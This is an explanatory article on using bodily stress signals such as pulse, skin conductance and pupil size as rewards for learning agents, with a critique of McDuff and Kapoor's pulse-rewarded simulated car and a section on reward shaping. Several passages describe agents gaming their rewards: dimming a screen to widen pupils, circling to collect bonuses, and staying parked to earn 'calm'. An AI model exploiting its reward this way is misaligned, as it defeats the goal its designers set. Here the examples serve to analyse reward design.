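# Skin conductance, pulse and other bodily stress signals as rewards for learning agents

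## What do skin conductance and pulse measure, and how can they become a reward?

A driver in a simulator turned sharply to avoid an obstacle, then hit a wall. The pulse wave in the driver's finger began to narrow before the impact. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) rewarded a simulated self-driving car for avoiding the kinds of scene that narrow a driver's pulse wave.

The car's reward is a physiological reward, a number that a computer calculates from a person's bodily signal, or from a model's prediction of that signal, and that a learning program tries to maximize. The signals depend on the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and other organs without deliberate control. Researchers have tried such rewards with simulated cars, games, virtual reality and robots. They usually want to estimate danger, discomfort or preference,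 but the sensors measure only how much a person sweats, how much blood reaches the finger, when the heart beats and how wide the pupil is.

### The nerves behind the signals

The sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system prepares the body for action (the "fight or flight" response), while the parasympathetic branch supports rest and digestion. The two branches largely oppose each other in the heart, but not in the skin. According to StatPearls' *Neuroanatomy, Sympathetic Nervous System* (2023), an entry in an online medical reference, sympathetic activity makes the heart beat faster and harder, and parasympathetic activity does the opposite. Sympathetic nerves also strongly constrict the small arteries of the skin and activate the sweat glands, with no opposing parasympathetic effect. A newer overview, StatPearls (2026), explains that parasympathetic fibres mostly serve the head,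 the internal organs and the genitals, and hardly reach the skin.

Sweating and blood flow in the skin are controlled by the sympathetic branch of the nervous system, while heart rate depends on both the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches. This makes the skin signals easier to interpret, but they also respond to things other than stress. Sweat glands cool the body in a warm room, and blood vessels in the skin help regulate its temperature. Sympathetic nerves also stay active when nothing stressful is happening, so no reading corresponds to zero stress.

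### What each signal measures

| Signal | Unit | Usual sensor | Under stress | Branch in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | microsiemens (µS) | two electrodes on fingers, palm or wrist | rises slowly | sympathetic |
| Skin conductance responses | µS, or number per minute | the same electrodes | larger and more frequent | sympathetic |
| Pulse amplitude | no fixed unit | light sensor on the finger | falls | sympathetic |
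| Heart rate | beats per minute | electrodes on the chest, or a light sensor | usually rises | both |
| Heart rate variability | milliseconds, for the commonest measure | as for heart rate | usually falls | mainly parasympathetic |
| Pupil size | millimetres | camera or eye tracker | widens | both |

To measure **skin conductance**, a device passes a small electric current between two electrodes, usually on the palm side of two fingers, and records how easily the current flows. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* explains that the sweat glands of the palms and soles respond to activity in the sympathetic nervous system. The more active these glands are, the better the skin conducts. The recording combines a slowly changing skin conductance level with brief skin conductance responses on top of it. A survey by Liu and Ning (2026), *Electrodermal Activity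 (EDA) for Stress Detection*, puts the level at roughly 2 to 20 microsiemens on average; it varies with the surroundings and from person to person. Each response rises for about one to three seconds and takes another two to ten to fall halfway back, so responses in quick succession overlap and software has to estimate where each began.

Whether an agent needs the skin conductance level or the brief responses depends on what it has to judge. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*, an experiment on how people react to threat, used the level to measure arousal over sustained periods and the brief responses to measure reactions to single startling stimuli. An agent that must learn whether a particular swerve was a mistake would need the responses, while one that adjusts the difficulty of a half-hour session could manage with the level.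 Liu and Ning cite high correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between skin conductance and stress, but these come from standard protocols, which remove many of the other things that could make a person sweat.

**Pulse amplitude** is the height of the wave that each heartbeat produces in a light signal from the fingertip. A small infrared lamp shines into the finger, and a receiver next to it picks up the returning light, which changes as the finger fills with blood. When sympathetic nerves constrict the skin's blood vessels, less blood arrives per beat and the wave shrinks. According to *From classic to cutting-edge*, a review of methods for studying breathing during sleep, this effect is generally strongest at the fingertip and much weaker at the forehead and ear.

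McDuff, Nishidate and colleagues (2020), in *Non-contact imaging of peripheral hemodynamics during cognitive and psychological stressors*, tested how well this works for mental stress. They filmed people's hands and faces at rest and while they listened to a stressful sound, named colours despite conflicting words (the Stroop task) and did mental arithmetic. The power of the pulse signal, which grows with the height of the wave, was 36% lower under stress on average. The drop was about half in the Stroop task, a little under a quarter in mental arithmetic and a fifth with the sound. The team warned against using a single threshold to tell who is stressed, because people differed too much.

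The absolute height of the pulse wave means very little. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, point out that it changes with the thickness of the tissue and the pressure of the sensor on the skin, which makes comparisons unreliable between people and even between two sessions with one person. McDuff and Kapoor dealt with this by rescaling the peaks of each recording to run from 0 to 1. That is sensible, but a value of 0.3 then means only that the peak was low for that driver on that drive, and two drivers with very different levels of fear can produce the same number.

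**Heart rate.** An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the body, gives the most exact timing of each beat. A light sensor is more convenient, but movement disrupts its readings more. Researchers report heart rate in beats per minute or as the interval between beats in milliseconds. Dividing 60,000 by either number gives the other.

Quigley and colleagues give the example of a typical 40-year-old whose heart, without sympathetic or parasympathetic input, would beat every 600 milliseconds, or 100 times a minute. At rest, sympathetic activity shortens that interval by 35 milliseconds and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280, giving 845 milliseconds, or about 71 beats a minute. Most of the nervous control at rest therefore slows the heart, so a drop in parasympathetic activity alone can speed it up a good deal. A rise in sympathetic activity,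 or a mixture of the two changes, can also speed it up, as happens when someone climbs stairs. Quigley and colleagues state that a change in the interval alone cannot show which of these changes in nervous activity happened.

**Heart rate variability.** The time between heartbeats varies in a healthy heart at rest. The most common measure of this variation is RMSSD (root mean square of successive differences), which compares each interval with the next. For intervals of 800, 840 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 40 and −30. Their squares are 1,600 and 900, the mean of the squares is 1,250, and the square root of that is about 35 milliseconds.

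This measure mostly reflects the parasympathetic branch, because only that branch acts fast enough to make one beat differ much from the next. Shaffer, McCraty and Zerr (2014), in *A healthy heart is not a metronome*, report that parasympathetic nerves act on the heart in under a second, while sympathetic nerves take more than five seconds. *A Narrative Review of HRV Metric Selection for Applied Monitoring* reports that atropine, which blocks parasympathetic signals, cuts RMSSD sharply, and that blocking sympathetic signals has less effect. A fall in variability is therefore at best indirect evidence of a fight-or-flight response.

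The size of the fall in heart rate variability varies widely between studies. In *Assessment of Ultra-Short Heart Variability Indices Derived by Smartphone Accelerometers*, the median dropped from 39 milliseconds at rest to 23 under mental stress in one-minute recordings, and ten-second recordings still showed a difference. In *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task*, 56 people took a memory test with and without social pressure, and the difference was reliable but only about 3.5 milliseconds. McDuff and colleagues used another measure, the balance between slow and fast fluctuations, which rose under stress in some people and fell in others. They suspected that noise in the video measurements had contributed. On this evidence, pulse amplitude looks like a safer reward than heart rate variability, and it needs a shorter recording.

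**Pupil size.** An eye tracker or an ordinary camera can measure the pupil without touching anyone, which *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration* counts as its greatest advantage over the other stress signals. Both branches of the autonomic nervous system help widen the pupil during emotion and effort, as Steinhauer and Roecklein explain in *Standards in Pupillography*. Mathot (2018), in *Pupillometry*, lists three kinds of response: pupils narrow in brightness, narrow when the eyes focus on something close, and widen with arousal and mental effort. *Current View of Diagnosing Small Fiber Neuropathy* puts the widening from arousal and mental effort at no more than half a millimetre, whereas going from light to dark can take the pupil from 1.5 to 9 millimetres. A game rewarded for wide pupils could therefore increase its reward by dimming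 the screen.

### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. Akalin and Loutfi (2020) set out the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in every state.

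A good policy does not chase the next reward alone. It maximises the expected return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+k+1}$ is a reward that arrives after the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a crash gives a reward of −10. This penalty enters the return as −10 if it is the very next reward ($k=0$), but as only about −1.2 if there are twenty time steps in between ($k=20$). An agent that gets no feedback until the crash has to learn from that one delayed penalty which of its many earlier actions was the mistake.

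The rewards in the formula can come from any source, such as points in a game, metres travelled, or the negative of a person's skin conductance.

### Three jobs for one signal

In the most direct arrangement, the live reward, a person wears the sensor while the agent learns, and each reading feeds into the reward as it arrives. *PulseRide* (2025) describes a robotic wheelchair that learns this way from its user's heart rate. Each participant first rests to give the system a baseline. The system then sets heart-rate thresholds for that person, which its reward function uses to tell moderate from extreme exertion. Pre-training lasts two minutes and fifteen seconds, and training another twenty minutes. The approach suits a device for one user, since the reward comes from that user, but someone has to be present throughout training, including while the agent still performs badly.

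With a reward predictor, people are needed only at the start. Researchers record bodily signals alongside what the person was seeing or doing, then train a model to estimate the signal from the scene. The model's estimate becomes the reward, so the agent can practise and crash any number of times without a person present. McDuff and Kapoor's car learned this way, using a network that estimated the driver's pulse amplitude from the view through the windscreen. The predictor can't account for anything missing from its inputs. If a driver was tense because of an argument that morning, a picture of the road doesn't show that. Its estimates are also unreliable in scenes unlike any in the recordings.

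A signal can also be part of the state, which means the agent observes it and takes it into account but isn't rewarded for changing it. For example, a tutoring robot might choose an easier exercise when a pupil's heart is racing, while its reward depends on the pupil's answers. The agent can then learn how to use information about a fast heartbeat, and the designer doesn't have to decide whether a fast heartbeat is good or bad.

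One signal can do two of these three jobs at once, and sometimes it should. If heart rate determines the reward but the agent cannot observe it, two situations that look identical to the agent may earn opposite rewards. Some sensors in an experiment do none of the three jobs. *PulseRide* recorded muscle activity during testing but used it only to check the results, not as an input to the agent.

### Lower, higher or steady

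Psychologists commonly describe emotions along two dimensions, valence and arousal (*Emotional valence through pupil*). Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and arousal is how intense it is, or how activated the person is. Terror and delight, for instance, are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. The bodily signals above mainly follow arousal. For example, *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy* notes that pupils widen in response to both pleasant and unpleasant stimuli.

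A designer who turns arousal into reward therefore has to decide whether higher or lower arousal is better, because the sensor doesn't measure that. Let $x$ be a measure of arousal. The simplest choice is to lower it, with a reward of $-x$. This makes sense where high arousal probably means danger or distress. McDuff and Kapoor took this approach with their car. Pulse amplitude falls as arousal rises, so they gave a larger reward for a larger amplitude. A horror game or a fairground ride might call for the opposite, a reward of $+x$, on the assumption that people came for the thrill.

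The remaining option is to hold arousal at a set point $x^*$, for instance with a reward of $-|x - x^*|$, which is highest when the signal $x$ equals $x^*$ and falls as it moves away in either direction. This suits exercise, where too little effort does no good and too much is unsafe. *PulseRide* takes this approach, but with a range for each user instead of a single point. An agent with a set-point reward especially needs the signal in its state, because the right action above the set point is often wrong below it.

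Designers rarely use a bodily reward alone, because a car rewarded only for keeping its passenger calm could score well by staying parked. They usually combine the bodily reward with an extrinsic reward, which is given for the task itself, such as for speed or distance covered. The bodily reward is called intrinsic because its source is independent of the task.

### Why not just ask?

In many experiments, people tell a machine directly what they think of it. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot that adapted its style of speech to its listener, who pressed a button worth either +1 or −1. Other researchers have users pick the better of two options. These ratings have a large advantage over any signal from a finger sensor, because the person has already decided whether what the machine did was good.

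But ratings take effort. As training goes on, people get bored or tired and give feedback less often, and they give more reward than punishment. Liu and Ning note that self-report questionnaires are biased and cannot follow stress continuously. A bodily signal can be recorded whether or not the person is paying attention to the agent. In McDuff and Kapoor's study, about twenty minutes of driving gave some 24,000 video frames per person, each paired with a pulse reading, which is more than anyone would rate by hand.

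Bodily signals can also give an agent earlier feedback. McDuff and Kapoor argue that a driver's body reacts to a risky situation well before an accident, even if the accident never happens. An agent penalized only for crashing learns nothing from a near miss, but it might learn from the driver's narrowing pulse. The timing advantage is smaller for slower signals such as skin conductance, which takes a second or more to reach the peak of its response. The agent also can't learn from a near miss that the driver didn't notice, and a driver who enjoys close calls may show the same narrow pulse as one who is terrified.

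## Can drivers' stress responses teach a simulated car to avoid collisions?

McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the early warning in a driver's pulse can help a simulated car learn. Cars that received a predicted pulse as part of their reward learned faster, and drove for longer before crashing, than cars rewarded only for the task. It is less clear whether the drivers' bodily responses caused the improvement, because almost any steady reward for avoiding danger might have helped, and the experiment compared the pulse with only one alternative.

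McDuff and Kapoor, both at Microsoft Research, released the work in 2018 and presented a revised version at ICLR 2019, a leading machine learning conference. In the revision, they replaced a subtitle about rewards that mimic the human nervous system with one about risk aversion, which fits the results better.

### From a finger to a reward

McDuff and Kapoor built a maze of walls and ramps in AirSim, a realistic driving simulator. Two men and two women, all with at least seven years' driving experience, each drove through the maze for about 20 minutes, looking for the exit. A light sensor on the index finger of their non-dominant hand recorded their pulse, and the simulator saved the view from the car 20 times a second. The same computer clock timed both recordings.

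Software then found the peak of each pulse wave. McDuff and Kapoor rescaled each driver's peaks to run from 0 to 1 and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to estimate the pulse amplitude from a camera frame. The network had eight layers and received each frame as a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels. It was trained to reduce the squared error between its estimates and the measured amplitudes.

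The four drives produced 101,734 frames but far fewer separate measurements of the pulse. At 75 beats a minute, a 20-minute drive contains about 1,500 beats, so each beat spans about 16 frames. Neighbouring beats are also similar, because blood vessels take seconds to constrict and relax.

McDuff and Kapoor trained a separate network for each driver and a fifth network on data from all four. They used the first three quarters of each drive for training and the last quarter for testing.

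| Driver | How stressful was the task? | Frames | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | a lot | 28,968 | 0.189 |
| Participant 2 | a lot | 23,005 | 0.100 |
| Participant 3 | a little | 23,789 | 0.102 |
| Participant 4 | a little | 25,972 | 0.116 |
| All four | | 101,734 | 0.115 |

The test error is the square root of the average squared error. An error of 0.1 means the network was typically off by about a tenth of the range between a driver's weakest and strongest pulse. The estimates also looked sensible, with low values for frames close to a wall or in a tight turn.

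All the results McDuff and Kapoor show for their learning cars come from participant 1's network, which had the largest test error. They do not explain the choice, but they report that the other networks led to similar results.

That choice matters because the network for participant 1 may have been no better than a fixed guess. The published paper compares the networks only with random guessing, which is very easy to beat. If the random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average squared error would be 1/12 higher than that of always guessing 0.5. Subtracting 1/12 from the random-guessing error for participant 1 would give the fixed guess an error of about 0.178, slightly lower than the network's 0.189.

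The network could still have learned something useful. If the driver's pulse was weaker overall in the last quarter of the drive, perhaps because the finger had cooled, the estimates might have risen and fallen at the right moments but been too high throughout. An error that is the same on both sides wouldn't affect an agent's choice between left and right, since the agent only needs to know which side is calmer. A correlation between estimated and real pulse on the test frames would have shown whether they rose and fell together, but the paper gives only the error.

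### What the simulated cars learned

The learning agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that receives the camera picture and estimates the return from each action. In this case the actions were a fixed set of steering angles. Training moves each estimate $Q(s,a)$, for an action $a$ in a situation $s$, towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the situation after the action and $a'$ stands for the actions available there. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A crash therefore lowers the estimate for the last action before it, and with more training the lower value spreads back to earlier actions.

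McDuff and Kapoor kept this method and changed the reward:

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde{r}$$

Here $r$ is the extrinsic reward and $\tilde{r}$ is the network's pulse estimate for the current frame, which is high for calm scenes. The agent is an ordinary DQN with no bodily reward when the weight $\lambda$ is 1, and it receives only the bodily reward when $\lambda$ is 0.

They tried three tasks:

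- **Speed:** $r$ is the car's speed at each moment.
- **Distance:** $r$ is the straight-line distance from the starting point.
- **Goal:** $r$ is 10 when the car reaches a goal.

In all three, a collision gives $r = -10$ and ends the episode, which is one attempt at the drive.

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the collision penalty shrinks to −2.5. A frame with an estimated pulse of 0.8 adds 0.6 to the reward, and one with an estimate of 0.2 adds 0.15, so the agent receives less reward in a tense scene than in a calm one. An estimate between 0 and 1 never makes the reward negative, although McDuff and Kapoor describe a negative reward that appears well before the car collides.

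For each value of $\lambda$, the researchers averaged ten training runs and judged them by the extrinsic reward alone. In all three tasks, agents learned faster from a mixture of the two rewards than from either alone. Values around 0.25 best combined fast learning with success at the task. Agents with a higher $\lambda$ did well at the task but needed more training, while those with a very low $\lambda$ became cautious early and could stay safe by hardly moving.

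McDuff and Kapoor measured caution by the length of an episode, since a crash ends it. Episodes grew longer sooner when $\lambda$ was low, and improved little when it was high. But measuring length in time can overstate caution, because a car that crawls will crash less often per minute even if it crashes just as often per kilometre. The speed task partly addresses this problem. Training with the mixed reward raised the scores in that task's graphs. If those scores are total rewards per episode, they are roughly the distance driven before the crash, which a car can't increase by crawling.

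Some of the smaller differences between the learning curves could be due to chance. McDuff and Kapoor count two averages as significantly different when their error bars do not overlap. Each bar extends one standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is, on either side, so bars of equal size stop overlapping when the averages are two standard errors apart. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* (Franz and Loftus, 2012) gives a stricter rule of thumb, that two independent averages should be about three standard errors apart.

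### Did the network only measure closeness to walls?

McDuff and Kapoor raised this question themselves. The network gave low values near walls, so perhaps it was an elaborate way of measuring distance. To find out, they trained another agent with the same $\lambda$ of 0.25 but replaced the pulse estimate with

$$1 - e^{-d}$$

where $d$ is the exact distance to the wall, which the simulator supplied. They ran this comparison on the speed task. The agent with the pulse reward earned more and drove for longer before crashing. They concluded that the network was far richer than a measure of distance, and suggested that it had picked up other dangers, such as turning at high speed and rolling the car.

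I would not conclude so much, because the distance formula is a weak baseline. It equals 0.63 at a distance of 1, 0.95 at 3 and 0.99 at 5. If the distances are in metres, the reward hardly changes until the car is within about three metres of a wall, and a car moving at five metres per second covers that distance in 0.6 seconds. The formula $1 - e^{-d/10}$ is just as simple and would be a much fairer comparison, because it would start to fall much earlier.

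The formula also treats a wall beside the car the same as a wall straight ahead. The camera faces forward, so a network that had learned only to estimate the free road ahead would have an advantage over the formula for reasons unrelated to pulse. The weight may also have favoured the pulse reward, because a $\lambda$ of 0.25 had worked well with the pulse and the distance reward might have done better with a different value.

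A more basic problem with the suggestion about high-speed turns is that the network estimates the pulse from a single camera frame, which does not show how fast the car is moving. The drivers' pulses in a tight corner reflect the speeds at which they took it. If the agent takes the same corner twice as fast, the picture and the reward are the same. An earlier experiment with a virtual car, *Towards personalized human AI interaction* (2017), gave its agent three successive frames at a time, from which a network can in principle work out speed.

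Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, raise a related objection to FNI-RL, an earlier driving program that subtracts a computed "fear" from the value of each action. They object that the program calculates fear from the current situation, so similar situations produce similar fear whatever the car does next. McDuff and Kapoor's reward has the same limitation, although the agent can still learn to avoid actions that lead to stressful situations.

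The comparison shows that the pulse network was a better reward than one distance formula in one task, but a network that had learned only the layout of the maze could also have beaten that formula.

### A bonus for every step without a crash

If the pulse network had failed completely and produced 0.5 for every frame, an agent with $\lambda = 0.25$ would still have received 0.375 at every step for not having crashed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted rewards from an endless drive would total 0.375 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.75, more than the 2.5 penalty for a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would total 37.5. The agent would have had a strong incentive to avoid collisions, although its reward contained no information about danger.

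Researchers who train simulated bodies to walk often add such a constant on purpose and call it a survival bonus. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker, and left the bonus out of the final scores to keep the comparison fair. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the agent struggled to discover even a basic gait. If the bonus is too large, an agent collects it and neglects the rest of the task.

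A steady positive reward can also do harm. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that an agent with a non-negative reward at every step may go round in circles to collect more and never finish the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for programs that learn rewards, includes a case where such a bias happens to suit the task and makes performance look better than it should. This could have happened in McDuff and Kapoor's experiment, since they took long episodes as evidence of caution and a constant bonus also makes episodes longer.

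The concern that a constant bonus explains the pulse reward's advantage is strongest in the goal task. The ordinary DQN receives nothing in that task until the car reaches the goal or crashes, so any reward at every step is a large change. In the speed task, the ordinary agent already receives a reward whenever the car moves, and the distance formula also gives a positive reward at every step. A constant bonus is therefore unlikely to explain the pulse reward's whole advantage in the speed task.

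Comparing the pulse reward with an ordinary driving reward would have been easy. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for each step without a collision among the usual rewards for driving agents, along with penalties for jerky steering and throttle. Many of these rewards arrive at every step, as the pulse reward does, and none requires a person wearing a finger sensor.

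A better control would be to shift each pulse recording by several minutes relative to its video, retrain the network and then train new cars on its estimates. The shifted pulse would have the same average and would rise and fall just as smoothly, but it would no longer match the scenes. If the new cars learned as well as the earlier ones, the benefit could not have come from the drivers' reactions to the road. If they learned more slowly, that would be the best evidence yet that those reactions contain useful information.

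Even then, the pulse might add no information beyond what the simulator already records. The same network could learn from the same videos to predict the seconds until the next collision, which would also give an early warning but need no bodily data. For a pulse reward to work better than this prediction, it would have to reflect something about a scene that the crash record leaves out, such as near misses.

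### Four drivers and no real danger

The sample was four people, regardless of how many frames they produced. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* explains that the sample size should count independent subjects, not the observations made on each of them. The ten training runs show how much the outcome varies by chance when the reward comes from one driver's network, but not how much it would vary from driver to driver. The other three networks reportedly gave similar results, which is encouraging, but that still covers only four people with years of experience. Beginners might tense up at harmless bends, and very confident drivers might not react to dangerous ones.

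The network trained on all four drivers had a test error of 0.115, close to the errors for participants 2 to 4 alone. This suggests that the four drivers' pulses responded to the maze in broadly similar ways, but the evidence is limited because the test frames came from the same four people as the training frames. Training on three drivers and testing on the fourth would have shown whether a network can predict a new driver's responses.

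McDuff and Kapoor were right to test on the last quarter of each drive. At 20 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the test frames into the training set. But the last quarter took place in the same maze, so the network may have trained on many of the same corners from earlier in the drive. The low errors are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar road. The rescaling also used the highest and lowest peaks of the entire recording, which let a little information about the test period into the training data.

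Hand movements may also have changed the signal by altering the sensor's pressure on the skin. A driver who gripped something during a sharp turn could have changed the reading without any change in stress, and sharp turns are where the researchers expected a stress response. Wearing the sensor on the non-dominant hand reduces this risk if that hand lay still. A grip or movement sensor would have helped to rule it out.

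Nobody could get hurt in the maze, yet all four drivers reported some stress, though two reported only a little. The likely causes include the effort of steering through narrow gaps and the frustration of not finding the exit. The cause hardly matters for training a simulated car, provided that the pulse narrows near obstacles, but it matters a good deal for McDuff and Kapoor's wider argument, which starts from the premise that the nervous system evolved to protect people from threats. Their data cannot separate fear of a crash from the effort of avoiding one, and a passenger on a real road may respond quite differently.

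### Later work, up to 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with more drivers or with a mismatched pulse. McDuff and Kapoor moved on to rewards based on smiles in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*.

In the closest later experiment, reported in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), Zhuang, Chang and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator while the car in front braked without warning. They trained a network to predict whether a scene would provoke a strong brain response, and subtracted the prediction from a simulated car's reward. In the braking task, their cars averaged a driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the same learning method without the brain signal. Cars trained on people's choices between pairs of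 video clips scored 66.

This experiment avoids the problem of the survival bonus, because the brain signal entered the reward as a penalty. A constant penalty at every step would, if anything, encourage a car to end the episode early. The advantage over the ordinary agent looks too large for chance, but the lead over the cars trained on people's choices could be chance, since each average comes from five training runs and the scores varied by more than 30 points. Unlike McDuff and Kapoor, Zhuang and colleagues tested their cars in a different simulated town from the one used for training. But they too compared their predictor only with other training methods, and not with a predictor trained on mismatched recordings. The predictor may simply have learned to recognise a braking car, which a programmer could have built into the reward directly.

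Other researchers have used fear as a reward signal without measuring human bodies. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, 2025) describes a fear reward inspired by the early development of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. A neural network with a memory generates this reward, and the agent learns to avoid situations that end its episode, even though the environment gives it no information about what went wrong.

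For cars, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, define fear as

$$F_t = \beta\,\hat{c}_t + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}_t$$

where $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, such as a collision, $\hat{\sigma}_t$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A group of neural networks supplies both numbers by predicting what will happen over the next few steps. When fear passes a threshold, a human or a backup program takes over the driving, and the car later learns from what the expert did. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations, so the car asks for help sooner. Fear also lowers the value of risky actions during learning, much as a low pulse estimate does in McDuff and Kapoor's method. Hu and colleagues tested the system in simulated traffic, on scenarios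 from recorded real traffic and with a real mobile robot, and found fewer safety violations.

Rong and colleagues likewise calculate fear from imagined future movements of the surrounding cars. Their program uses an ordinary driving policy when fear is mild and switches to an emergency braking policy when it is strong.

These systems give an early warning, which was the main attraction of the pulse, without recording anybody. The fear that Hu and colleagues compute also depends on the action the car is about to take, unlike an estimate from a single frame. No published study seems to have compared computed risk with a pulse reward on the same task. I expect computed risk to work better for avoiding collisions, because it predicts the collision itself, while the pulse is only an indirect sign of it.

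Pulse might still be worth measuring to detect driving that is unpleasant but not dangerous. If a car passes a wall with ten centimetres to spare, a good collision predictor may correctly rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the person inside may hate it. McDuff and Kapoor scored their cars only on progress and crashes, so they could not have detected an improvement in comfort.

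## Does a bodily reward only speed up learning, or does it change the goal?

A bodily reward can change the goal or only speed up learning, depending on how the designer adds it to the task reward. McDuff and Kapoor rewarded their simulated cars for calm at every step, which sped up learning but could also change which way of driving scored best. A designer can instead reward only changes in calm, using a formula that keeps the same way of driving best. The right choice depends on whether a person's unease matters in itself or only as a warning of a crash.

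Reward shaping means adding reward to guide an agent before the task reward arrives, and it can fail badly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 1, and the agent can repeat them forever.

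### Why a difference of potentials leaves the goal alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with a much higher potential, and a penalty of about the same size for moving back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding these bonuses and penalties doesn't change the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return.

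The proof works because almost all the bonuses cancel. Over three steps, they add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, as in any telescoping sum. Over $T$ steps the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as the drive goes on. The remaining $-\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

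In episodes that end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not have time to vanish, so an agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state that this must include episodes that stop because of a time limit.

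Other kinds of bonus may change the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this part of the theorem means only that no other form of bonus preserves the optimal policy in every possible environment. A particular bonus can still preserve it in a particular environment.

Müller and Kudenko point out that a constant bonus $c$ at every step is equivalent to a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state, so it does not change the goal if the task never ends. If a crash ends the episode, the potential there has to be zero, and the two are no longer equivalent. The constant then becomes a survival bonus, like the one in McDuff and Kapoor's pulse reward, and can change the goal.

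### When parking beats driving

McDuff and Kapoor's reward, $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde r$, is a weighted sum of the task reward $r$ and the predicted calm $\tilde r$. It pays for the level of calm, so nothing cancels, and a car that stays somewhere calm is paid again at every step. Suppose that driving earns a task reward of 0.8 per step with a calm of 0.5, while standing still earns no task reward but has a calm of 0.9:

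| | Standing still | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward per step | 0 | 0.8 |
| Calm | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum with λ = 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.575 |
| Weighted sum with λ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Standing still wins at $\lambda = 0.25$, and driving wins at $\lambda = 0.5$. The switch comes where the two rewards are equal:

$$0.8\lambda + 0.5(1-\lambda) = 0.9(1-\lambda), \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

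Below one third, staying parked is the optimal policy under this reward, so more training or a better learning algorithm would not get the car moving.

As in this example, McDuff and Kapoor's agents with a low $\lambda$ stayed safe by hardly moving. (The paper describes the controls only as a set of steering angles, so it is unclear how the cars slowed down.) But a $\lambda$ of 0.25 worked well in their experiment, while here it keeps the car parked. The switching point depends on the size of the task reward, so a weight that works for one task can immobilize the car in another. If driving earned 5 per step instead of 0.8, the switch would come at a $\lambda$ of about 0.07.

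### Paying for changes in calm

If calm is the potential, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and $F$ is added to the full task reward, standing still no longer earns a positive bonus. Calm stays at 0.9 while the car is parked, so the bonus is $0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.009$ per step.

Setting off brings a larger penalty at first than standing still. The car's calm drops from 0.9 to 0.5, which gives a bonus of $0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.9 = -0.405$, and each later step at a calm of 0.5 gives −0.005. Over an endless drive, these discounted penalties add up to −0.9, the same as for the car that never moves. The total returns therefore differ only because of the task reward, and are 79.1 for driving and −0.9 for standing still.

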